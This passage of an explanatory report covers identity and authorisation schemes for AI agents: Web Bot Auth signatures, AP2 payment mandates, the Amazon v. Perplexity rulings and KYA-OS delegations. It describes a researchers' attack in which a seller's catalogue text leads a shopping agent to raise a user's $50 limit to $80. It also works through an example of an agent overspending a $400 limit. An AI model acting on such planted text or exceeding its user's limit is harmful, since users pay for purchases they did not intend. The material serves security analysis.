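A web request normally includes a user-agent string, a line of text naming the browser or program that sent it. The sender writes this line and can put anything in it. Gary Illyes of Google says that posing as Googlebot, the program that collects pages for Google's search engine, takes 30 seconds (Rijo, 2026, *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*). Even an honest agent built on Chrome's engine may call itself Chrome so that pages display properly.

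A network (IP) address is harder to fake, because the site sends its reply there. But it identifies a machine, and agents often run on machines rented from a cloud provider, which may give the same address to another customer next week. The IETF draft that defines Web Bot Auth, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), adds that a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. An agent on Ana's laptop has the same address as Ana, so a site can't use the address to tell them apart.

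### How an agent signs a request

Suppose the ticket seller's sub-agent looks up fares to Lisbon on the airline's website.

1. The ticket seller generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file called a key directory, at a fixed path on its own domain.
2. The sub-agent chooses which parts of its request to sign. It must include the airline's domain or the full address of the page, and it must state when the signature expires.
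3. It computes the signature with the private key and adds three lines to the request.
4. The airline finds the ticket seller's domain in one of those lines, fetches the key directory over an encrypted connection and keeps a copy for later requests.
5. The airline checks the signature and the expiry time, then decides how to treat the request.

With the long values shortened, the request might look like this:

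```
GET /fares?to=LIS HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://ticketseller.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796472000; expires=1796472060;
    keyid="poqkLG..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:YWdlbn...:
```

"Signature-Agent" gives the domain that hosts the key directory. "Signature-Input" lists what the signature covers: the method (GET, a request to read something), the airline's domain, the path "/fares" and the "Signature-Agent" line. It also contains the start and end times of the signature's one-minute lifetime, a fingerprint of the key and a tag for the protocol. The last line is the signature.

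The path does not include "to=LIS", so anyone who copied these lines within the minute could search for fares to another city. This hardly matters for a fare search but could matter for a purchase. The $640 price would usually be in the body of the request, and the signature covers the body only if the agent adds a fingerprint of it. Meunier and Major made this optional because most automated requests only read pages.

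Signing only the airline's domain is riskier, because a copied signature then works for any page on the site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it does not check for reused signatures.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody holding one of the ticket seller's private keys signed those parts of the request. The agent's identifier is the web address of the key directory, so sites will still recognise the agent after the seller replaces its keys. The airline has to look up each key together with the address where it was published. Otherwise an impostor could get the airline to store a key from the impostor's own directory, then sign a request with that key while naming the ticket seller.

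The signature does not show who runs the domain, whether they are honest, or whether anyone authorised the request, so the airline would learn nothing from it about Ana or her $1,200 limit. The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, excludes authenticating the end user, scoring bots' reputations and defining a vocabulary for their intentions.

The protocol also does not cover delegation. If Ana's agent works through a browser that another company hosts, both the agent and the browser can sign the request, and the browser's signature can cover the agent's. This shows the airline that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

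The airline can immediately block the ticket seller's directory address with one entry. A dishonest operator can return under a new domain. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want their clients to be recognized.

A stolen key is a harder problem because the protocol has no revocation. The ticket seller can remove the key from its directory, but each site will accept the key until its stored copy of the directory expires, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's example. A site that cannot reach the directory must keep its old copy, or an outage at the ticket seller would disable the seller's agents everywhere. Browser makers made a similar choice when they accepted certificates without an OCSP response. That choice is probably safer here, because a thief would have to cut off many websites from the directory,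 not just one victim.

### Who signs and who checks

Companies began using Web Bot Auth long before the IETF agreed on a text. Cloudflare added the signatures to its programme for verified bots on 1 July 2025, and in August it created a separate category for agents that individual users direct. The IETF approved the working group's charter that October and planned to have a specification ready for final approval by April 2026. The group missed that date and did not adopt Meunier and Major's draft until 1 September.

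Several large companies now sign at least some requests. OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent, according to Rijo's explainer. Google signs some requests from its browsing agent, Google-Agent, but calls this experimental and advises sites to keep relying mainly on address checks. Meta started signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it, and the bot-detection company DataDome noticed. Few Muse requests had a signature by the end of that month (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*).

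Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which other companies use to run agents, signs browser traffic with its own key. A site can therefore trace a request to Amazon but needs Amazon's help to identify the customer behind it. Amazon plans to introduce keys for individual customers.

Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and Vercel, Shopify and the login provider Stytch have added support. Visa and Mastercard use the same kind of signature in their agent payment schemes. A website can check signatures itself, but a company like Cloudflare usually does it before the request reaches the site. This saves work because thousands of sites can share one copy of each key directory.

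### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven agents published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a site could check. Six used Chrome-like user-agent strings and home or local network addresses, which makes them look like people.

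These figures reflect what developers have documented more than how their agents behave, since a developer may identify an agent without saying so publicly. The six may not all be deliberately disguised, because an agent running in a user's own browser has that user's IP address anyway. The figures also count products, so they don't show what share of agent traffic comes from agents that identify themselves.

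There seems to be no newer count of the same kind. The signing by Google and Meta suggests that adoption has grown somewhat since then, but mostly among agents that run on a company's own servers. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) expects other agents to work inside the customer's own browser session, where a site can hardly detect them, as South also argued. He recommends checking signatures where they exist, and also limiting the action itself with spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo mistakes, all of which work on unsigned agents too.

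### The case for verified agents

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) cites figures showing that bots make up about 35% of Wikimedia's traffic and over half of Cloudflare's. Even welcome bots can slow a site down or raise its costs. A site that can't tell bots apart has to guess from their behavior, and may block Ana's agent along with a program that is copying every page. With signatures, the airline could let in a search engine, cap the ticket seller's searches and turn away anyone who falsely claims to be either. Signatures also make it harder for an impostor to damage an agent operator's reputation.

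Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) adds that agents act for millions of people, but websites can detect only an intermediary, not the user. The company wants sites to be able to identify such traffic and allow it safely, and it also has a commercial reason to want this. On the day it added signatures to its bot programme, it opened a trial of a service that lets sites charge crawlers for access, which requires knowing who is crawling.

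### Who keeps the list of accepted agents

Anyone with a domain can publish a key directory and sign requests without permission. But a signature is useful only if sites treat the signer better than an unknown visitor, and many sites leave that decision to the company that handles their incoming traffic. Cloudflare, for example, counts an operator's traffic as verified only after the operator registers its key directory with the company. A developer whom Cloudflare rejects could have trouble on a large part of the web, much as a certificate authority does when a browser maker stops trusting it.

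This worry dominated the working group's meeting in Montréal in November 2025. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), the chairs gave up on detailed proposals and returned to discussing what problem the group was trying to solve. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, sending a bot to see what prices a shop shows to anonymous visitors. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it better prices. He feared that Web Bot Auth would mainly give preferential access to operators with money. Mark Nottingham, who had helped start the effort, acknowledged that bots build up reputations over time and that this could favour a few of them.

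Alissa Cooper questioned whether identity was the right thing to check, since sites care about how a bot behaves. Her objection is strongest for overload, which a site can often limit without knowing who is responsible. It is weaker for purchases, where a seller such as an airline may need someone to pursue after the agent has gone.

Thibault Meunier, the draft's lead author, replied that he also wanted to get bots fair access to the internet. The charter directs the group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to write about the effects on the openness of the web. Cloudflare and Amazon engineers have proposed a more concrete remedy in IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a common format for lists of key directories and for files in which agents describe themselves. Different organisations could publish such lists, and a site could follow several. *Hosted Key Directories for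 Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) describes directories hosted by a third party, which could help developers who have no suitable server of their own.

These proposals make small developers easier to find, but sites can still turn those developers away. The airline would still have to choose which lists to follow, and the easiest choice is to use those its network provider has already enabled. John Levine compared the problem to email, where reputation systems are still imperfect after three decades. Email is not a very encouraging precedent for newcomers, because a few large mailbox providers decide much of what gets delivered, even though anyone may run a mail server.

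### Admitting bots without naming them

Eric Rescorla had argued in Montréal that sites should protect themselves from heavy traffic without singling out particular bots. The draft he then wrote with Richard Barnes of Cisco proposes a way to do it:

1. A bot's operator registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks it against a published policy. The anchor might require a registered company, for example, or a payment of $100.
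2. The anchor gives the bot a signed endorsement.
3. At a new site, the bot uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique that shows it holds a valid endorsement without revealing which one.
4. The site, or a service working for it, issues the bot a credential that allows a limited number of requests.

The proof also contains a number that stays the same for that bot at that site during a set period, so the bot cannot use one endorsement to collect several credentials. The site learns only which anchor approved the bot. A shop could therefore limit how many prices the Consumer Reports bot looks up, but could not use the credential to block that bot alone.

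This sacrifices accountability. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a site cannot audit individual bots or keep lists of those it accepts and rejects. If an agent started booking forty seats, the airline's limit might stop it, but the credential would not help anyone find the operator.

The scheme also does little to change who controls which bots are admitted. Bots need credentials that work almost everywhere, which is easiest with a few anchors, and Rescorla and Barnes suggest that a large network company could act as its own anchor. Such a company could not follow a bot from site to site or refuse it at just one customer's site, but it could still decline to register the bot's operator.

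The two camps overlap, since Meunier also co-authored the system on which the anonymous scheme builds. The agenda for the group's July 2026 meeting gave each draft 40 minutes (IETF, 2026). The anonymous scheme is at an earlier stage and, according to its draft, has not had much security analysis.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

All these schemes leave the agent to decide whether to sign its requests. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because the assistant did not identify itself, alleging that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Amazon wanted shopping agents to identify themselves so that it could decide whether to admit them.

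Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user has the same permissions as the user, so it does not need to announce itself. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts that Perplexity also called the suit an attempt to suppress a competitor that undermines Amazon's advertising. Amazon could lose advertising revenue, since an assistant that goes straight to the cheapest kettle ignores the sponsored ones. Hardt kept the agent's identifier from the airline in most modes of AAuth partly to prevent a service from shutting out a competitor in this way.

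The main legal question was whether Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against unauthorised access to computers. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that it had, by continuing to access Amazon's systems after Amazon told it to stop. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents on those systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. She relied on the Power Ventures case, in which an appeals court ruled against a company that kept entering Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account owners had given permission.

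Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the injunction during the appeal. Civil-liberties groups and the maker of Firefox supported Perplexity in briefs that included EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). On 4 August the court lifted the injunction. It held that when a user sends the assistant to Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the CFAA or the similar California law.

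Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The court concluded that the assistant cannot operate wholly independently, because it depends on both the user's direction and those instructions.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

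### What the rulings leave undecided

In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit considered two statutes and decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under them. The summary of *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes further than the ruling when it says that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) notes that the case has returned to the trial court, and Cooley points out that contract and tort claims remain open. A site whose terms require agents to identify themselves may still be able to enforce those terms.

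Lifting an injunction also doesn't require Amazon to serve Comet. Amazon can still try to detect and block it, while Perplexity tries to avoid detection. If Comet signed its requests, Amazon could block it with a single rule, so Perplexity has little reason to sign unless sites promise something in return.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on the facts presented, which may not fit other agents. Comet contacts Amazon from the user's own computer. ChatGPT agent runs its browser on OpenAI's servers, which looks more like Power Ventures, whose own systems connected to Facebook. A court might say that OpenAI, not the user, accesses the site. Requests from agents on a company's servers are also the easiest to sign, because the private key never has to leave the company. An agent that identifies itself may therefore have less legal protection than one that looks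 like its user.

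## Signed mandates for payments made by agents

When Ana buys a ticket herself, the airline and the bank that issued her card assume that she saw the price and chose to pay it. If she later disputes the charge, they mostly have to work out whether she or a thief used the card. If an agent buys the ticket, it may also have misunderstood her, or a web page may have tricked it into buying something else. The card details are genuine either way, and a signed web request would show the airline only which service's agent sent the order. PayPal warns that without a common standard it will be unclear whether merchants, card issuers or payment networks are accountable.

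A mandate is a signed statement of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. In September 2025, Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is built on mandates. More than 60 companies supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Version 0.2, from April 2026, reorganised the mandates and added support for purchases made while the user is away.

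### AP2's two mandates

The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent buys. The Payment Mandate covers how much it pays, to whom and from which card or account. It goes to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds the user's payment details, and to the company that processes the merchant's payments. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, and a closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines them as follows:

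| Mandate | Who signs it | Main contents | Link to the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | The user or the agent's provider | Acceptable items and merchants | Names the key of the agent that may use it |
| Open Payment | The user or the agent's provider | Spending limit and acceptable payees | Names the agent's key; contains a fingerprint of the open Checkout Mandate |
| Closed Checkout | The same signer if the user is present; otherwise the agent | The merchant's signed order | Contains a fingerprint of that order |
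| Closed Payment | The same signer if the user is present; otherwise the agent | Amount, payee and card or account | Contains the same fingerprint |

Suppose Ana is at her computer while her agent buys a ticket directly from the airline:

1. The agent chooses a flight, and the airline returns a signed order with the flight and the price.
2. The agent drafts both closed mandates and passes them to a trusted surface, a confirmation screen run by ordinary software, not by an AI model.
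3. The screen shows Ana the details. She approves them, for example with a face scan, and the software signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the airline. The airline compares the mandate with the order it signed, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that order.
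6. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

If someone changes the price or attaches the Payment Mandate to a different order, the fingerprints no longer match. But AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* acknowledges that an ordinary checkout page could often do the same job here, because Ana approves the final order herself.

Mandates matter more when Ana is away. She approves open mandates in advance, and when the agent finds a suitable flight, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them together with the open ones. Each closed mandate contains a fingerprint of the open one, so the airline can trace the agent's signature back to Ana's approval.

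Ana can sign the open mandates with a digital credential in a wallet on her phone, or the company that provides the agent can sign them after showing her the confirmation screen. If the company signs, Ana needs no such credential, but merchants and credential providers need a trust list of agent companies. And if Ana and the company disagree about what she approved, the main evidence is the company's own signature.

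### A $400 limit and a $430 fare

Suppose Ana wants to return to Lisbon for a holiday. She tells her agent to buy a seat on a particular flight if the fare falls to $400 or less in the next day, approves the open mandates and closes her laptop. In readable form, with long values shortened, the open Payment Mandate might contain:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
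      "currency": "USD", "max": 40000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "airline_1", "name": "Airline" }] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "FzLoxb..." }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "x": "QpSyxP..." } },
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796558400
}
```

The maximum is in cents. The "payment.reference" entry contains the fingerprint of the open Checkout Mandate, and "cnf" contains the agent's public key. The last two fields give the mandate a lifetime of one day.

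The fare falls only to $430, but the agent tries to buy the seat anyway:

1. The airline signs an order for $430.
2. The agent signs closed mandates for that order, with a payment amount of 43000. Ordinary code in the agent's software could have caught the error at this point, but suppose it did not.
3. The credential provider finds the signatures, the payee and the fingerprints correct. It then compares 43000 with the maximum of 40000 and refuses to issue a payment token.
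4. It sends the agent a signed receipt containing an error. AP2 defines some errors that end the attempt and another that lets the agent ask Ana to approve the purchase herself.

The airline would not have caught the mistake, because AP2's standard limits for the Checkout Mandate cover items and merchants but not prices. This helps Ana, because an airline that knew she would pay $400 would have little reason to offer her the seat for $350. An airline that processes its own payments might see her price limit anyway.

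Four signed documents remain as evidence: the $400 limit, the airline's $430 order, the agent's closed Payment Mandate and the error receipt, which contains a fingerprint of that mandate. They show that the agent exceeded the limit and that the credential provider stopped the payment. If the provider had let the payment through, there would be a success receipt instead of the error receipt, and the documents would show the provider's mistake. An investigator may have to collect them from several companies, and AP2 does not specify how long each company must keep them or how to request them.

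The $400 maximum applies to each purchase, so a faulty agent could try to use the same open mandate for forty orders worth up to $16,000 in total. AP2 forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but compliance depends on the agent's own software. Under AP2, credential providers and payment processors may reject such duplicates but are not required to.

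If Ana changes her mind, the agent's software is supposed to let her manage her active mandates. If that software has gone wrong, she may have to ask her bank to block the card or wait for the mandate to expire. Version 0.2 also leaves out delegation between agents, so it defines no way to record that Ana's agent hired the ticket seller's sub-agent.

### Using a mandate twice

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (February 2026), Lan, Kaul and two colleagues at eBay examined how AP2 mandates could be reused. They point out that agents often retry failed requests and run tasks in parallel, so an agent may submit a valid mandate twice even with no attacker involved. Mandates can also end up in debugging logs, where somebody can copy them. AP2's first version did not require merchants to accept each mandate only once, nor did it require a strict check at the moment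 of payment that the mandate was meant for that merchant.

The researchers propose a gateway in front of the merchant's payment system that makes two checks in addition to checking the signature and expiry time. The gateway first computes a fingerprint of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action, and compares it with the one in the signed mandate. This check, called context binding, stops someone from using the mandate for a different purpose. The gateway then looks up the mandate's single-use number and rejects the mandate if that number has appeared before, which stops replay.

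A simulation with a mock merchant tested the gateway against three attacks: submitting a mandate again in the same context, submitting it in a different one, and redirecting it to a different context. A basic verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of them, and the full gateway stopped all three. The single-use check alone stopped only the first attack, while context binding alone stopped only the other two. At 10,000 requests per second, the full set of checks took about 3.8 milliseconds on average, mostly for verifying signatures.

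The contrast between 0% and 100% is weak evidence about real payment systems, because the researchers left both checks out of the basic verifier and chose attacks that the checks reject by design. A real payment processor may already look for duplicates. The more useful findings are that a merchant needs both checks and that they add little overhead. The proposed gateway rejects mandates more than 60 seconds old, which suits a mandate signed at the moment of purchase but not an open one that an agent holds for a day while waiting for a cheaper fare.

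*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 0.2 added defences against replay, though the check for overlapping purchases is still optional. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) modelled AP2 and three other protocols, using software to search for sequences of messages that break a stated rule. The team examined 86 cases and found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. In many such failures, each step is valid on its own but the final payment or delivery doesn't match what the user authorised. The team validated ten of the findings with working code or other executable tests, so some of the rest may matter less in practice.

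### Approval is not the same as intent

Lan and colleagues concede that their gateway cannot help when somebody tricks an agent into obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purchase. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on a test system, which they built because they found no complete public deployment of AP2. In their attack, a user asks for a camera costing at most $50. The seller's catalogue says that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, so the agent drafts a mandate with the higher limit. The user accepts the explanation and approves the mandate, and the seller charges $80 with every signature valid.

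An ordinary seller could not carry out the attack at will, because it also depended on a faulty change to the instructions for the agent component that compares mandates with the user's request. The researchers recommend that the confirmation screen show the exact maximum and reject any amount above the user's original limit.

A signed mandate therefore shows at most what the user approved. AP2's documentation describes mandates as proof of the user's intent, which is a stronger claim. Even the approval is certain only if the screen showed Ana exactly what the software signed, and she may not have read the screen. If she asks for Saturday's flight but the agent lists Friday's, and she approves it without noticing, the mandate makes Friday look like her choice.

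Mistakes about what a buyer wants are common in tests. On 5 November Visa (2026) published a benchmark in which 22 AI models attempted 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television, and had to learn the buyer's needs through conversation. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, with pass rates ranging from 28.9% for the worst model to 82.2% for the best. The failure rate probably overstates how often a shopper would get the wrong product, because a model could also fail by choosing a suitable product without having learned enough to justify the choice.

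In a payment dispute, a buyer's approval may be enough to hold them to the purchase. A person who clicks on the wrong date on an airline's website has also approved the wrong flight, and the airline would not normally owe a refund for the mistake. But with an agent, Ana approves a choice the agent prepared, and she may have seen none of the alternatives. Keeping her original request with the mandate would help an investigator work out whether she or the agent made the mistake, but she would lose some privacy.

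### How Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI and Stripe differ

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, is mainly a way to recognise agents. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* describe how the agent signs its requests to the merchant's website, as in Web Bot Auth. According to Visa, the signed information includes whether the agent intends to look up or buy a product, data that helps the merchant recognise the customer, and payment information. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that Visa vets each agent before giving it a key. This gives the airline a trust list that it would otherwise lack and that somebody else maintains. It also gives Visa power over agent developers, much like Google's power over certificate authorities.

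Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records what the user authorised. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) reports that Mastercard developed it with Google to work with AP2. Verifiable Intent is therefore more a complement to AP2 than a competitor.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol lets an agent platform such as ChatGPT use a merchant's existing checkout and payment systems. According to Jiang and colleagues, the agent's payment token expires and is limited to a particular amount, currency, merchant and checkout session. If Ana's token had a $400 maximum, a $430 charge would also fail. Requests between companies are signed, but the protocol includes no signed mandate from Ana, so proof that she set the limit would have to come from the platform's records.

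| Protocol | What the signature covers | Who decides which agents to accept | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user's limits, the order and the payment | Merchants and credential providers | Left to payment networks |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's requests to the merchant | Visa, then the merchant | Depends on card rules and law |
| Verifiable Intent | The user's authorisation | Mastercard, for agents in its own payment programme | Depends on card rules and law |
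| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Requests between the platform and the merchant | The merchant, for each platform | Depends on the payment method's rules and law |

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Card networks' rules, contracts and consumer law, rather than any of these protocols, determine who pays when a payment is disputed. AP2 is meant to supply evidence for those decisions. When a customer successfully disputes an online card purchase, the merchant usually bears the loss unless the bank had authenticated the customer. US law generally caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50.

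It is less clear whether a purchase by Ana's own agent is unauthorised. Regulation E, the US rule for debit cards and electronic transfers, generally treats a payment as authorised if the customer gave the payer access to the account, even if the payer exceeds the customer's permission. This changes once the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The rule was written with people in mind, but if courts applied it to agents, Ana might have to pay the $430 despite her limit. She could argue that the credential provider had learned of the limit in advance from the signed mandate. If the mandate itself had the wrong date, it would support the airline's case instead.

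Ana's bank may not see the mandate. Merchants, banks and card networks do not routinely share information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, has published a draft framework to give them access to this information and is asking for comments.

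### FIDO's work and actual use

In April 2026 Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. According to FIDO, members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group on how agents authenticate and receive authority. Companies with competing designs therefore have to agree on a common one. FIDO's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* calls the two contributions a foundation that members will evaluate and develop further, so the final standard may differ from both.

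FIDO can still make large changes to AP2 while few merchants depend on it, but later changes would be slower. For safety, AP2 requires anyone checking a mandate to reject it if it contains an unfamiliar type of limit. A new type, such as a limit on airline baggage fees, would therefore work only with companies that had updated their software.

The other protocols may not converge soon. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies were working in September to make their protocols compatible. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, PYMNTS (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one.

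Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in late October and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). But *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported the same week that agents were still making few purchases. More than 85 European companies have since joined Visa's programme for testing how to accept payments from agents, and over 40 banks were already taking part, according to medianet's *Visa erweitert „Agentic Ready“-Programm auf Händler, Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026).

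Some people are shopping through agents without waiting for the standards. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Meta said in October that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent and that purchases averaged over $200. The average does not show how many people bought anything. Small payments between programs are already common. Jiang and colleagues cite more than 75 million transactions in 30 days on x402, a protocol that lets software pay for data or an online service as part of a web request.

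## Credentials that tie an agent to a verified person

A payment mandate can show that somebody set a $400 limit, but the airline may not know who set it, or whether the same person is behind a thousand other agents. Ana could link her agent to herself in three ways. Her employer could vouch for it. A digital wallet, an app on her phone that stores credentials, could sign a statement that the agent acts for her. Or she could use a proof of personhood, which shows that a unique human is behind the agent without naming her.

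| Link | Who vouches | What the airline learns | Who could name Ana later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company credential | Her employer | The company, and perhaps the employee | The employer |
| Delegation from a wallet | Ana, and whoever checked her identity | Whatever her credential reveals | The airline or the credential's issuer |
| Proof of personhood | An organisation that checks that people are unique | That a real person is behind the agent | Ideally nobody |

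Companies can already issue the first kind with the workload systems that AIMS builds on. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to NIST from a company that sells credential software, recommends giving each agent a lasting identity that belongs to its organisation, plus short-lived permissions for each task. The record should lead back to a legal person, which can be the company itself. The airline can then pursue the company and may never need Ana's name. If a thief copies the agent's key, the company can stop renewing the credential but is responsible for the damage in the meantime. But Ana's employer won't vouch for the agent that books her holiday, and she may not want her employer to know about her other errands.

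### Identifiers and credentials without a shared login

A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name that its owner controls with a private key, without an account at a login company. Vouched's *Identity, Delegation & Proofs* describes two common kinds, neither of which shows who the owner is. A "did:key" identifier is derived from the public key, so anyone can create one instantly, but replacing the key means starting again with a new identifier. A "did:web" identifier points to a file on the owner's domain, where the owner can replace the key. However, anyone who takes over the domain also takes over the identifier, and checking the file relies on the same kind of web certificates that DigiNotar's intruder forged.

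A verifiable credential supplies that information. It is a signed statement in a standard format, such as a government's statement of Ana's name, birth date and address. She keeps it in her wallet. The airline can check the signature without contacting the government, but it still needs a trust list of issuers.

Selective disclosure lets Ana show only part of the credential. In one common method:

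1. The issuer attaches a random value to each fact, computes a fingerprint of each pair and signs the list of fingerprints.
2. Ana sends the airline the signed list, her birth date and the random value that goes with it.
3. The airline recomputes that one fingerprint, finds it in the list and checks the signature.

The random values stop the airline from working out the hidden facts by trying every possible address. But the signed list is the same each time Ana uses it, so two companies that compare records can tell they dealt with the same customer. Her wallet can prevent this by using a fresh copy of the credential for each company, or a zero-knowledge proof that also hides the signature.

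Selective disclosure also does little for privacy if every website demands every fact in a credential. W3C (2026), the web's main standards body, is drafting a threat model for credentials about people. It covers human rights as well as security, and starts with how people present these credentials to websites.

### KYA-OS

KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) is a specification for wallet-style delegation, not an operating system. Vouched, which sells identity checks, developed it as an addition to MCP. Vouched donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, in March 2026, according to the foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026).

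Two Vouched employees, Keisner and Hobbs, in *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, compare it to a power of attorney. A company that has never met the attorney can rely on a notarised document that names the client and the attorney and says what the attorney may do. Likewise, the agent presents its own DID, a credential that identifies the user, and a delegation. In Vouched's version it works roughly like this:

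1. Ana's agent asks to book a flight, and a web page shows her the permissions it wants.
2. She approves, and Vouched creates a signed delegation.
3. For each request, the agent signs a proof that refers to the delegation. The proof works once and typically expires after five minutes.
4. The airline's software checks the proof and asks Vouched whether the delegation is still valid.

Software can also request a delegation directly. Using the fields in Vouched's *Managing Delegations*, the request for Ana's agent might be:

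```json
{
  "agent_did": "did:web:travelagent.example",
  "user_did": "did:key:z6Mkha...",
  "scopes": ["flights:book"],
  "expires_in_days": 1,
  "constraints": { "max_calls": 1 }
}
```

The one-call limit would stop an agent stuck in a loop from booking forty seats. Vouched's documented constraints don't include a spending limit, so Ana would still need a payment mandate for her $400 limit.

The "user_did" field is optional, so a company with the right API key can create a delegation that names no user. When a delegation does name a user, the airline still has to find out how Ana's identity was checked before it relies on the link between her and the agent, because Vouched accepts many kinds of user identity, from a password to a verified government ID.

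As with DPoP, a copied delegation is of little use without the agent's key, which only the agent may hold under the specification. Vouched admits that it breaks this rule for agents it hosts, because it stores their encrypted private keys on its own servers. A break-in there could expose many agents at once. Ana could also approve a stranger's agent for a fee, but a strong identity check would link the agent's actions to her name.

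A delegation can last up to 365 days, so revocation matters more here than with a five-minute token. Vouched rejects any new proof that refers to a revoked delegation. Under the specification, revoking one delegation also cancels every delegation that depends on it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's reference code, *kya-os-mcp*, lists this feature, but Vouched's own service doesn't have it yet. The service checks only the last delegation in a chain, so the ticket seller's sub-agent could still pass after Ana had withdrawn her own agent's permission.

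There is little evidence of real use. When Vouched and the Decentralized Identity Foundation released version 1.0.0, about four months after the donation, they reported nearly 10,000 visitors to the protocol's web resources, which measures interest more than adoption. Keisner and Hobbs mention one online merchant that let agents buy things with "KYA-OS-aligned tooling". Future adoption figures will also be hard to interpret, because the lowest of the three compliance levels accepts existing login identifiers, and only the second level and above require support for revocation.

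### The case for personhood credentials

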